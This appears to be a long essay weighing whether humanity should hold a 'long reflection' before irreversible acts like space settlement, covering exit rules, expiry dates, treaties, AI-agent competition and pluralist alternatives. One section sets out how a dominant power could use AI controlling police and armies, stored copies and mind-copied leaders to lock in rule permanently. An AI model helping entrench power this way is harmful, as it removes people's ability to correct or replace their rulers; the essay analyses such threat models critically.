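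Estlund stops the regress with a moral claim. He argued in a 1998 article that anyone who requires laws to be acceptable to all reasonable people must hold that this requirement is true, not merely that reasonable people accept it. Otherwise any group could call itself the reasonable one and appeal to its own approval. This seems right, but it means a reflection regime would have to treat at least one disputed moral principle as settled before the reflection began.

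The remaining approach is to start with a tolerable procedure and improve it. Buchanan and Keohane offer their standard only "for the time being" and want institutions to let people revise even the terms on which they hold officials to account. Habermas similarly describes a constitution as a project that later generations continue and correct. MacAskill's one-year temporary constitution would fit this approach. The approach requires less initial agreement than the others, but it assumes that early mistakes will remain correctable. Somebody still has to write the first draft, including the clause on who may amend it, and a faction that controlled that clause could block changes to all the others.

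## Could the reflection regime become permanent?

A faction that controlled the amendment clause could keep a long reflection going after everybody else had finished reflecting. The regime could also persist without a faction, because its founders made it too hard to end or because people grew fond of it.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill accepts in *What We Owe the Future* that his plan needs some lock-in of its own. He argues that if nobody intervened, cultural evolution would decide how the future goes, and the ideologies that build the strongest armies and try to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. He concludes that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox.

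It resembles the paradox of tolerance, which the philosopher Karl Popper described in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If a society tolerates even people who want to abolish tolerance, they may succeed, so it has to be ready to suppress some of them. Popper would leave intolerant movements alone as long as others could answer them with arguments and public opinion kept them in check. He claimed a right to use force only because such movements might teach their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

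A reflection regime could copy that limit by letting anyone argue that humanity should settle the stars now, while stopping only the people who build the ships. But MacAskill's problem is harder than Popper's in one way, because a government can lift its ban on a violent party if the danger passes, whereas a lock-in works only if later people can't easily undo it. The founders must therefore guess which protections will still be wise in a thousand years.

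Hanson raises a different worry in his book review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. A central power strong enough to promote reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could itself lock in everyone's values, and he complains that MacAskill never considers this risk. Hanson thinks competition might also make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster under bodies with the power to regulate competition. He therefore prefers the slower of the two dangers, which is reasonable but doesn't help anyone who thinks the values that prevail in an arms race would be terrible.

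### Getting used to it

In his 2021 criticism, Hanson described how a reflection regime could last forever without anybody planning it. He assumed that it would have to hold back nearly all social change, since small choices add up to large ones. People would grow up in a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see that world as proper, even ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group that liked things as they were could keep it in place.

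Stocker had raised a similar question a year earlier, asking why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. Some of them would also have jobs to lose. By year 300, the reflection would have inspectors, judges and professors whose parents and grandparents had done the same work.

Yet people don't always come to love the arrangements they inherit. Hanson himself points out, when arguing against MacAskill, that firms, clubs, cities and nations outlive their members and still change their values greatly. Citizens who had heard the same debate all their lives might be desperate to leave the regime. But if every group had a veto, a single group that was content with the regime could stop them.

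### The exit rule in numbers

The exit rule can determine whether the reflection ends, even when support for ending it is high. Suppose the world has twenty blocs with one vote each, and each bloc independently has a 0.9 probability of voting to end the reflection. If the rule requires unanimity, a vote succeeds with probability 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If it requires 14 of the 20 votes, the probability is about 99.8%.

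A unanimity requirement looks less alarming if people can vote again. Over ten independent votes, the chance that at least one passes is 73%. A veto alone therefore doesn't make the regime permanent, at least while most people want to leave and people can change their minds between votes.

Attitudes matter more than the number of attempts:

| Chance that each bloc favours ending | All 20 must agree | 14 of 20 must agree |
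|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 61% |
| 50% | about one in a million | 6% |

Hanson's mechanism lowers the blocs' willingness to end the regime, which corresponds to moving down this table. Suppose the regime holds a vote every century, and each bloc's willingness starts at 90% and falls by a tenth between votes, to 81%, then 73%, and so on. Under unanimity, the chance that any vote ever passes is less than 14%, even if the votes continue forever, and nearly all of that chance comes from the first vote. A vote is far more likely to pass under the 14-of-20 rule, provided people use it early. If the founders forbade any vote until the sixth century, each bloc's willingness would by then have fallen to 53%, and the vote would have only a 10% chance of passing.

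The weakest assumption here is that votes are independent. If a bloc opposes ending the reflection for religious reasons, it will probably oppose it again next century. In the extreme case, where each bloc has a 10% chance of being permanently opposed, holding ten votes instead of one leaves the chance of ending the reflection at 12%. Blocs also influence each other. If all twenty always voted the same way, a unanimous vote would pass 90% of the time. A bloc might also vote no without wanting the reflection to continue, because the others would pay for its consent.

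### Leaving too soon

A low threshold avoids the trap but creates the opposite problem, because a brief majority could end the reflection permanently. Suppose the reflection is going badly, most people know it, and each bloc favours ending it with a probability of only 0.3. Under simple majority rule, which takes 11 of the 20, a vote to end would still pass 1.7% of the time. With annual votes, the chance that at least one passed within a century would be 82%. Ships launched after such a vote would never come back, even though the majority might last only a season.

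Wrongly ending the reflection is worse than wrongly continuing it, because people can vote again only until they launch the ships. This supports requiring a supermajority and holding votes fairly rarely. With a threshold of 14 of 20 and a vote every 25 years, the chance that such a doubtful world ends the reflection within a thousand years is about 1%. Requiring two successful votes a generation apart would also help, and would rarely stop a willing world, since at 90% support both would pass more than 99% of the time.

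It would also be sensible to separate the decision to end the regime from the decision to permit irreversible acts. People could vote to dismiss the politicians who direct the inspectors, open the archives and abolish any censorship, while keeping the ban on starships. This works only up to a point, because somebody would still have to enforce the remaining ban, and the enforcers would be a surviving part of the regime.

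### Would people ever agree enough to stop?

So far the blocs have voted on whether to end the reflection, not on what to do next. Ord hopes they will end it because they have found an answer. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes a future good and be moved to act on it. Their conclusion is notable because MacAskill is one of the long reflection's best-known advocates.

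People already agree about a lot, but mostly about means such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people's ultimate aims will diverge, as they would for the two kinds of utilitarian in MacAskill's earlier example. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, when Mormons were under intense pressure from the US government, the president of their church received a revelation that they should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

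People have also done very little reflecting so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two walkers who set out from the same place in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. The formal version models each person's views as a random walk on a plane, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time.

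That model is discouraging when applied to the exit rule. Suppose two blocs can agree on an ending only if their views lie within a certain distance of each other, and that the chance of this is 90% after a century of reflection. Under the model, that chance falls to 21% after 1,000 years and 2.3% after 10,000. A regime that waited for agreement would have had its best chance near the start, so extending the reflection would make agreement less likely.

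Real reflection differs from a random walk because people who talk to each other limit how far their views drift apart. Moral truths, if they exist, might also lead everyone to the same views. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that such truths would make convergence more likely. But they expect that a true morality would strike most people as weird or even alien, so people might accept it without acting on it, or avoid learning it. If there are no moral truths, it's hard to see what would make people with different starting points agree. Even two converts to the same form of utilitarianism would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had.

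Better advice may not help much. People could ask AI advisers to simulate millions of years of reflection on their behalf, but they might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do today. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection also might not persuade them now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

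They put more hope in partial agreement and trade. A majority with ordinary moral views could turn the Milky Way into its utopia while a small group of total utilitarians took every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Such a deal could satisfy a rule that requires unanimity to end the reflection, without anybody changing their mind. It would also let the reflection end much sooner, since bargaining takes less time than finding the truth.

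Such a deal offers nothing to a bloc that wants the galaxies left empty, or to one that expects settlers to spread suffering. If ending the regime requires unanimity, either bloc could keep it going forever. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that groups will make threats to extract concessions, and a bloc with a veto could threaten to block anyone impatient to leave.

### When the wrong people hold the option

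The case for waiting depends on option value, which depends on who will be choosing. Winston Oswald-Drummond made this point about preventing extinction in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023). Some people who aren't sure whether humanity's future will be good still want to prevent extinction, arguing that later generations could shut civilisation down if it turned out badly. Oswald-Drummond replies that the inhabitants of a really terrible future would probably lack the motivation to stop or the ability to coordinate, because if they had both, their world would not have become so terrible.

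An earlier article by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, took the same view of option value but defended preventing extinction on other grounds. They expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people would today.

None of them was writing about reflection regimes, but their argument also applies to an exit rule. Suppose a hundred regimes have the same clause requiring them to close in year 1,000. Eighty have stayed honest, and 95% of those close on time. The other twenty have been taken over by people who enjoy ruling, and only 5% of those close on time. Overall, 77 of the hundred close on schedule, which is a fairly good rate, but they include only one of the twenty that most needed to close.

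By the same figures, 19 of the 23 regimes that stay past their end date are corrupt. Outsiders should therefore be suspicious of any request for more time, although an honest regime might have a good reason to make one. They might insist that new people take over if the reflection continues.

A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post added that option value works best when the person keeping the options open is the one who will later use them. This isn't true of humanity as a whole, and someone who trusts their own future judgement may have much less trust in the choices of eight billion strangers or those strangers' descendants. The commenter imagined machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and first hold a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue. However carefully the machines thought about it, the outcome would be no better for anyone else.

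One reply is that honest successors aren't a matter of luck, because elections, open records and rival centres of power all make them more likely. Most of MacAskill's rules are meant to do this. The reply is right, but it means that the value of waiting depends on how well those safeguards work over a very long time, as well as on the length of the future and the size of present moral errors.

### What advanced AI would change

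Until now time has been on the side of people who wanted to change things. Rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, and officials reinterpret the rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, might remove these limits. MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution indefinitely could take four steps:

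1. Build an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give that AI control of the police and the army, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution and consult the AI when its meaning is disputed.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions, which go on learning, have kept their goals.

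The last step is supposed to prevent drift. MacAskill compares it to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. But in 1791 Hamilton thought the Constitution allowed a national bank and Madison thought it didn't. By 1816 Madison had accepted that it did, and as president he signed the charter of a new one. A stored copy of the Madison of 1791 would still call the bank unconstitutional, which would keep the interpretation stable but lose what the living Madison learned in 25 years.

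Hanson doubts that the scheme would work. He points out that software can be copied forever, yet it often changes and consistently rots. Reloading an original is a partial answer, since later versions can be checked against it. But it is unclear whether anyone could specify a constitution so exactly that an AI would apply it as its founders wished to cases they never imagined, and better storage wouldn't solve that problem.

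MacAskill lists other ways power could become more durable. Leaders who didn't age could keep their posts. He imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Parents or governments might be able to choose the values of the next generation. A regime that designed its own citizens would not need to spy on them, because they would sincerely support it. Values could become entrenched even without a dictator, if ordinary people made sure that their children shared the moral views of the day. Hanson worries that people would get used to a static world, but people whose values were chosen this way could accept it from the start.

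Rulers wouldn't need all the tools of permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and keeps doubling. Ten such steps would take it past 10,000 years. If each step had a 10% chance of failing, the government would have only a 35% chance of getting that far. But if its methods improved, so that the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each step, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81%. Ord uses similar arithmetic to show how humanity could survive indefinitely if it keeps reducing its risks, but anyone who could protect a long reflection that well could also protect a bad one.

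AI would make a 10,000-year reflection much more feasible than the fate of past treaties and constitutions suggests, because cheating would be harder and institutions wouldn't decay. But it would also remove most of the ways unwanted governments have ended. The founders might therefore end up with a structure that nobody can overturn, whereas MacAskill, in his essay on viatopia, asks for one that is hard to overturn.

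### Expiry dates

The obvious remedy is to give the regime an end date. The classic argument for one is *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not restrict how the next generation uses it. Using a French mortality table, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time, because the majority that made it would no longer exist.

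Jefferson considered the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that a power of repeal is not equivalent to an expiry date. The people can't easily assemble and are unequally represented, factions seize the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A bad law can therefore survive for years after most people have turned against it. A unanimous exit rule has the same problem. Jefferson's solution is to make laws expire when people can't agree on whether to keep them.

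Under Jefferson's method, a law's term ends when most of the adults who passed it have died. If advanced medicine stopped people ageing, that might take many centuries, and his own reasoning would then allow nearly perpetual laws.

Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He liked the idea as a curb on one generation's power to burden the next, but he thought it could not work as a general rule. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each deadline would create factions that might not otherwise exist. If the renewal came late, there would be no lawful government in the meantime, and property rights would lapse along with the laws behind them. He also argued that the dead have some claim on the living, who benefit from what earlier generations built and from the debts they took on to repel invaders.

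Madison's fear of an interregnum applies more strongly to a reflection regime than it did to a national government. Courts could sort out most of the mess if property law lapsed for a month, but any starships launched during a month-long lapse in the ban would be gone. One way to fix this is to let the regime's other powers expire on the date but keep the ban for a few more years, so that a missed deadline could still be corrected. Madison's point about inheritance also helps the regime's defenders, because people born into a safe world owe something to those who made it safe. But that debt doesn't necessarily require them to wait another 900 years.

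An expiry date also transfers the veto from blocs that want to keep the regime to blocs that want to end it. If all twenty blocs must agree to renew the regime and each is 90% likely to agree, it has only a 12% chance of surviving its first renewal. If an easier rule made each renewal 99% likely to pass, a regime that needed renewal every 19 years would have a 59% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.5% chance of lasting 10,000. An effective Jeffersonian clause would make permanence very unlikely and the longer proposed reflections nearly as unlikely.

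Renewal tends to become a habit. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The United Nations sent peacekeepers to Cyprus in March 1964 on a three-month mandate, and they were still there sixty years later. The Cyprus renewals may well have been wise, but both cases suggest that officials find it easier to extend something that exists than to explain what went wrong after they let it lapse. A renewal clause would probably work better if the regime had to persuade people who didn't depend on it, and automatically lost its powers if it couldn't.

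### Intelsat and Antarctica

Interim agreements go further than renewal clauses, because they oblige the parties to redesign the institution. MacAskill's favourite example is again Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States held 60.1% of the voting shares under the first agreements, although important decisions needed a supermajority. It got these favourable terms quickly because it promised to renegotiate them, and it kept the promise.

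The United States, then the dominant power, let other countries renegotiate an agreement that suited it, but its reasons may not apply to a reflection regime. It wanted allies in the Cold War, and countries unhappy with Intelsat could hope to build alternatives. National satellite systems competed with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Competition contributed as much as any clause to ending Intelsat's special position, and the main purpose of a reflection regime is to prevent competition.

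MacAskill's plans for AI have the same problem. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), he draws heavily on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. He also says that most of the gains would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. If the monopoly held, no competitor could do to the project what the cable companies did to Intelsat.

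The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is closer to a long reflection, since it postpones a question without answering it. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, some of the claims overlapped, and many other countries recognised none of them. The treaty does not require any country to give up its claim, but it bans new claims, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its case. Claimants therefore lose little by waiting and have no reason to race. A treaty on the stars could use the same rule, so that a power which held back for a thousand years would not weaken its position when the time came to divide them.

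The Antarctic Treaty allowed any country with full voting rights to call a conference to review it after 30 years. That date passed in 1991 and none of them did. Instead they agreed to ban mining. A review of the ban becomes easier to call in 2048, though many people wrongly believe the ban expires then. Changing it would require ratification by three quarters of the voting countries, including all 26 that had a vote when they adopted it, so any one of the 26 could keep the ban in place.

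However, the negotiators gave countries a way out. A conference can approve a change by a majority of the member countries, including three quarters of the original 26. If an approved change hasn't come into force within three years, any country may give notice and leave two years later. A lone objector can therefore delay the end of the ban, but it can't bind the others forever once most of them have voted for a change.

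This seems a good compromise for a continent. If one country left and opened a mine, the others could impose sanctions, and most of Antarctica would still be untouched. For starships, the safety valve would stop a single bloc from making the regime permanent, since the others could vote to end it and leave about five years later. But after such a vote, one departing power could end the reflection for everyone, even if the rest had changed their minds. The Antarctic negotiators could accept that risk because mining there has never been very profitable, whereas settling the galaxies is expected to be.

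### Who could enforce the end?

An expiry date on the reflection regime works only if somebody can enforce it when the regime refuses to go. Roman dictators held emergency powers for at most six months, and this limit held for about three centuries, while dictators commanded soldiers who answered to the republic. Then in 82 BC Sulla took Rome with an army loyal to himself and became dictator with no fixed term, and in 44 BC Caesar became dictator for life.

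England's Parliament built that dependence into law. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and for most of the next two centuries Parliament gave its consent through Mutiny Acts that usually ran for about a year. If the law on military discipline lapsed, commanders would lose their legal power to punish soldiers who disobeyed, so the army's authority could end without anyone having to defeat it. Parliament must renew the modern successor to this arrangement every five years.

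A reflection regime could use the same principle if its inspectors were unarmed and relied on forces lent by member states for a fixed term. The states would take their forces home on the end date. But a regime that depends on the great powers for its forces can't restrain them if they decide to leave early, and one with enough force of its own to restrain them can also stay in place past its end date. Spreading the forces among many blocs would prevent any small group from prolonging or breaking the regime, but it would not help if most of the blocs had come to like the regime, as Hanson expects.

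AI could also be used to enforce an end date. MacAskill suggests in the Forethought essay on path-dependence that two countries could bind themselves with a treaty enforced by their own military and police AIs, if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do. Such systems could also be built to stop obeying the regime in year 1,000 unless 14 of the 20 blocs had voted to renew it. Unlike human officials, they would have no careers to protect and no attachment to the world they grew up in. But the clause would be reliable only if nobody could change it for a thousand years, including people who discovered in year 400 that the date or the voting rule was a mistake. If the founders let those people correct it, officials who wanted to stay in power could use the same procedure.

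## Can people reflect without a special regime?

If nobody can be sure that a reflection regime would end on time, alternatives are worth considering. Writers have suggested several ways people could reflect without one. AI systems could compete on people's behalf, societies could reflect continuously instead of for a set period, people could divide into many communities and move between them, or an AI could work out what everyone would want after reflecting.

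### Letting AI systems compete

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed decoupling, which means letting competition continue while shielding deliberation from its results. He uses "deliberation" to mean learning, talking and working out what one wants, and "competition" to mean making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that competition changes the people who take part, because it rewards whatever wins and whatever spreads. After a century of struggle, they may no longer want what they wanted at the start.

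In Christiano's example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have decided what they want. But they would have to stop economic growth as well as fighting, since any growth could give one of them an advantage later. Instead, each has an AI that competes for them by earning money and keeping them safe. Alice and Bob spend their time thinking, and once they reach a conclusion, they tell their AIs how to use what the AIs have gained.

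One way to decouple deliberation from competition is to pause, so that deliberation finishes before competition starts. A long reflection would be a very long pause. But decoupling can also let both happen at once, in which case nobody has to hold back growth, and a power that keeps growing isn't defecting.

Suppose Alice starts with 60% of the world's wealth, Bob has the other 40%, and their AIs are equally good at investing. After a century of rapid growth, the shares are still 60% and 40%, whether Alice has spent the time fishing or reading philosophy. In Christiano's picture of a good outcome, many of the people alive today go on living recognisable lives, with less hunger and illness, and change themselves slowly even though they could do so faster. They would still decide the future, because their AIs would maintain their share of the world's wealth.

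The shares stay fixed only if the AIs perform almost equally well. If Alice's AI earns 5% a year and Bob's earns 4%, her share rises from 60% to about 80% in a century. The gap could result from the owners' values. Bob may insist on checking every new version of his AI before he trusts it with his fortune, while Alice is happy for any successor to prosper, so she upgrades at once. Competition would then still select among values, favouring people who care least about preserving theirs.

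An AI in a strange enough situation might also not know what its owner would want. It would then have to ask, interrupting the owner's thinking, which it was supposed to protect. And the scheme depends on AI that reliably does what its owner intends, which developers can't yet guarantee.

Christiano is more worried about persuasion. People learn from each other and settle their differences by talking, so talking is part of deliberation. But Alice gains if Bob adopts her view, which gives her a motive to filter what she tells him, exploit his fears, or race to become cleverer than he is. If they think separately to avoid this, they lose whatever they could have taught each other, and either may come back hostile. They could agree on rules against manipulation, but somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to separate deliberation from competition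 completely.

Competition can also interfere with bargaining. Early on, when neither knows who will end up richer, Alice and Bob would both gladly promise to treat each other well. If they talk slowly while their AIs compete quickly, the winner will be obvious before they have agreed on anything, and will have less reason to be generous. Christiano suggests that they could quickly make one small agreement not to learn the result until they have negotiated a fuller one. He admits this is a pretty weird solution.

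### What competition does for thinking

Christiano also thinks competition keeps people honest, so the prospect of losing it frightens him a little. He imagines a person who never thinks about how to use her resources, a community whose bad habits of reasoning lead it to insane conclusions, and a careless man who will sooner or later build a dangerous AI or drive himself mad. In a competitive world, they would gradually lose influence to more sensible people. Under perfect decoupling, they would keep their full shares forever and could spend them on projects that no one really likes. He would therefore keep some safer kinds of competition, such as states competing on "being a great place to live".

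Critics of deliberative democracy have a similar worry about ordinary politics. In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, Ian Shapiro (2017) argues that deliberation undermines the competition between political programmes that healthy democracies depend on. He adds that people with intense preferences and plenty of money can easily take over institutions designed for deliberation. Voters can replace a party whose policies fail, but they have no rival to turn to once a forum has reached a consensus. Like Goldstein and Salib's case for elections, though, this argument applies only to mistakes that voters can still notice and correct.

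In the comments on Christiano's proposal, Wei Dai went much further, suggesting that human deliberation may have got as far as it did only because of competition. On this account, the Enlightenment's standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered and to raise their living standards. Without that pressure, standards could drift like clothing fashions, since people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves. Dai thought the decline had already begun, citing local policy debates in which arguments carried more or less weight depending on the speaker's race or sex, and friends who were certain that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen.

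Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent decline. He also noted that threats of violence and insecure property are essential in many cases where societies decline badly, and a decoupled world would have less of both.

Christiano guessed that bad deliberation would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones. Competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. On these guesses, the discipline of competition would save about 5% of the future's potential value, so decoupling is worthwhile if competition would otherwise lose more than that by distorting people's values. Dai expected a total loss of well over half. If competition could prevent even half of that, its discipline would save more than 25%, and decoupling would look reckless.

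I find Christiano's reply reasonable but not very reassuring. The world has never had secure property, universal comfort and no serious competition all at once, so we have no historical evidence of how people would argue under those conditions.

### The pause comes back

Christiano thinks most of the avoidable loss would come from people locking in a mistaken view, perhaps by having their AIs make it permanent. He is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. This would ban one kind of irreversible act, and somebody would have to enforce the ban.

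Space settlement makes more of the regime necessary again. Ships travelling close to the speed of light could carry some people permanently out of contact with the rest, ending deliberation between them. When a reader raised this, Christiano answered that he expects strong global coordination before anyone settles other stars, and that each year of delay would lose only about a billionth of the future's value. He had been imagining ten years or more for human deliberation, perhaps up to a generation, though he wasn't sure that even this was realistic. Decoupling may therefore shorten the pause and postpone it, but not remove the need for one.

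He expects the politics to be messy, because any version of decoupling will help some people at others' expense. Some would prefer a pause, perhaps because it would make a rival's weapons or AI less valuable. People who can afford advertising, or whose views sound best in a shouting match, will resist limits on persuasion. Anyone who only wants something from Earth to spread across the universe benefits when competition overwhelms deliberation, since competition tends to produce expansion.

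Decoupling also protects whatever distribution of wealth exists when it begins, so an AI would have no share to preserve for people who start with nothing. To make the arrangement fair to the poor, governments would have to redistribute wealth first, and people disagree about how much redistribution is fair for the same reasons they disagree about the good life.

### Reflection that never stops

The EA Forum Wiki notes that it may make no sense to divide humanity's strategy into two stages, with safety first and reflection afterwards, because becoming safe may itself require irreversible decisions. Owen Cotton-Barratt's alternative, which he calls good reflective governance, needs no separate stage. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* describes it as a system of government that keeps examining its past decisions, anticipates new problems and supports institutions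 that can learn.

Cotton-Barratt thinks of a society that reasons well enough and starts from decent enough values as a basin of attraction, a set of conditions that a system tends to stay in once it has entered them. Such a society will want its successors to reason at least as well. It could then reach an excellent future without anybody having planned how to get there.

He doesn't think anyone should try to design this society yet. People can usually make specific plans less than 20 years ahead and can foresee very little beyond a thousand. In the meantime, he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action. He is more afraid of leaving out something essential than of including too much, since good reflection can later discard what doesn't matter. But he warns that a thoughtful dictatorship could settle into a stable state of its own and permanently miss what is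 valuable.

This approach avoids several problems of a reflection regime. Nobody has to declare a period of reflection open, and its end doesn't depend on a single vote that could come too early or fail. It is also close to the ordinary liberal life that Goldstein and Salib defend. But good habits of thought don't prevent anyone from launching a ship to settle space.

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) offer part of an answer in *The Choice Transition*. They point out that blind forces have shaped most of history: first physics, then evolution, then the spread of ideas. The choice transition is the point at which somebody becomes able to see new forces coming and shape them well enough to stay in control. That would require foresight, concern for the long run and the ability to coordinate. They think the transition will very likely happen eventually and is unlikely ever to be reversed.

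A long reflection needn't put one ruler in charge. Many factions with different aims could agree to block developments that none of them wanted, and AI could make such agreements much easier. An AI inspector could examine a rival's laboratory without leaking its secrets. Two governments could let AI agents exchange confidential information, find a fair bargain and then delete the agents. If these tools worked, people could protect irreversible choices through these agreements, with less need for a central body that had its own army.

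But the essay's possible winners include an immortal dictator and a single dominant state. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D also describe a long reflection as a natural thing to do soon after the transition, so their argument doesn't really support doing without one. They quote C. S. Lewis's warning in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that a generation able to make its descendants whatever it pleases would leave them weaker, however wonderful the machines it passed on.

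Without a general ban, society would have to judge irreversible proposals as they came up. Suppose each 25-year generation faces one proposal that would ruin the future, and has a 98% chance of rejecting it. The chance of rejecting all 40 in a thousand years is about 45%. A standing ban would do better if repealing it were harder than passing a single bad proposal.

People might instead create a permanent body to review such proposals, but a weak one may not survive. In 2001 Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations, which could examine bills and ask for time to comment on them. Parliament let the post of commissioner lapse in 2006, after one term, partly because members thought the commission interfered too much in their work. A body strong enough to resist being closed would be a reflection regime with no exit rule, since the reflection it protected would never finish.

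Time may also be short. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, though people can influence what gets locked in and when. If so, a society that relied on gradually improving its habits of thought might make permanent choices before those habits had improved much. Those choices would favour whoever was in office, or most persuasive, at the time. Continuous reflection also would not produce the final answer that Ord hopes for, because its institutions would keep every answer open to revision.

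### Many communities and a right to leave

People who can't agree on how to live could live apart. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued for a meta-utopia, a framework for many communities, on the grounds that people differ too much for one society to be best for all of them. People leave communities they dislike and copy popular ones. He compared this to a filter, in which people try many societies and drop the failures instead of designing the best one in advance. A community could ban books or hold all property in common, as long as its members had chosen it and could leave.

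Two later writers use the image of an archipelago. Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), pictures groups as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He wants the state to keep the peace between them without trying to make each one just. In a fictional version from 2014 by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, a wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony, so communists, monks and libertarians can each build the community they want.

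The idea works best for disagreements that argument is unlikely to settle. A hermit and a merchant don't need to convert each other if each can live among people who agree with them, and neither has to wait a thousand years for humanity to decide who is right. Yet few people seem to have applied the idea to the distant future. When Aldred compiled the *Long Reflection Reading List*, he looked for work on whether to divide the reachable universe among everyone or combine their preferences. He found no real discussion, and Alexander's story was one of the two most relevant pieces he found.

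None of the three writers leaves the communities entirely alone. Nozick wants a central authority to stop communities from invading each other and to settle their disputes, and Alexander's islands share a government called UniGov. Such an authority would have to do more than keep the peace.

A right to leave means little if a community can lock its gates or keep everything a departing member owns, or if nobody will take that person in. Kukathas recognises that people can really leave only if there is a wider society open to them. If every island may choose its members, they may all turn away a sick man with no money, leaving him nowhere to go. Somebody has to make sure that at least one island will accept him, and make the others help pay for it.

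Children haven't chosen their community. Nozick thought they should somehow learn about the alternatives, but saw that their parents might consider it vital to prevent this. UniGov makes sure that children know they can leave. Kukathas would not go so far, and accepts that toleration means allowing some communities to leave children unschooled or without conventional medical care. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in 2002 that girls in strict communities often receive the least education and marry the youngest, so the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. A common power could protect those girls only by interfering in how communities raise their children, which many communities would have formed to avoid.

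**Borders.** Alexander's settlers begin with empty islands. Nobody on Earth does, so someone must decide who gets which land and what happens when a community outgrows its share, as the growing community in the earlier example soon would.

Space has plenty of empty land, but its distances make leaving harder. Someone born in a settlement ten light-years from the next one would need a century to reach it at a tenth of the speed of light, and even a call for help would take ten years. Aldred found nothing very relevant on how an institution could govern communities so far apart. The right to leave is therefore worth most while people stay close together, which is a reason to stop them from scattering.

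The framework also needs a rule against acts that close off everyone else's options. A community that sent probes to every reachable galaxy wouldn't have invaded anybody, and all its members might be free to leave, but it would have taken nearly everything the other communities could ever use. The common power would have to prevent that too, which would give it much the same authority over launches as a reflection regime, even if it had far fewer duties at home.

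Nozick knew that his framework wouldn't please everyone. It can accommodate utopians who want only to live by their ideal somewhere, and those who want to persuade everybody to join them. It frustrates those who would force their ideal on everyone, which seems acceptable, but it also frustrates people who can't accept cruelty in another community. A slave there could appeal to the right to leave, but a chicken could not, so anyone who adopts the framework has already taken a view on whose interests the common power should defend.

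### Calculating what people would want

The last alternative is to have a machine do the reflecting. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first AI far beyond human ability should work out what humankind would want on reflection, and act on that.

The simplest example in Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is really in box B. A helper who knows this can say that Fred, in a sense, wants box B. The AI that Yudkowsky proposes would make the same kind of correction on a vast scale. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

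Yudkowsky lists three things that should make the AI more cautious:

- **Spread:** the person's future wishes are hard to predict.
- **Muddle:** the wishes contradict each other. Fred might not want a banana if he had one, and yet complain if he didn't.
- **Distance:** the wishes would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

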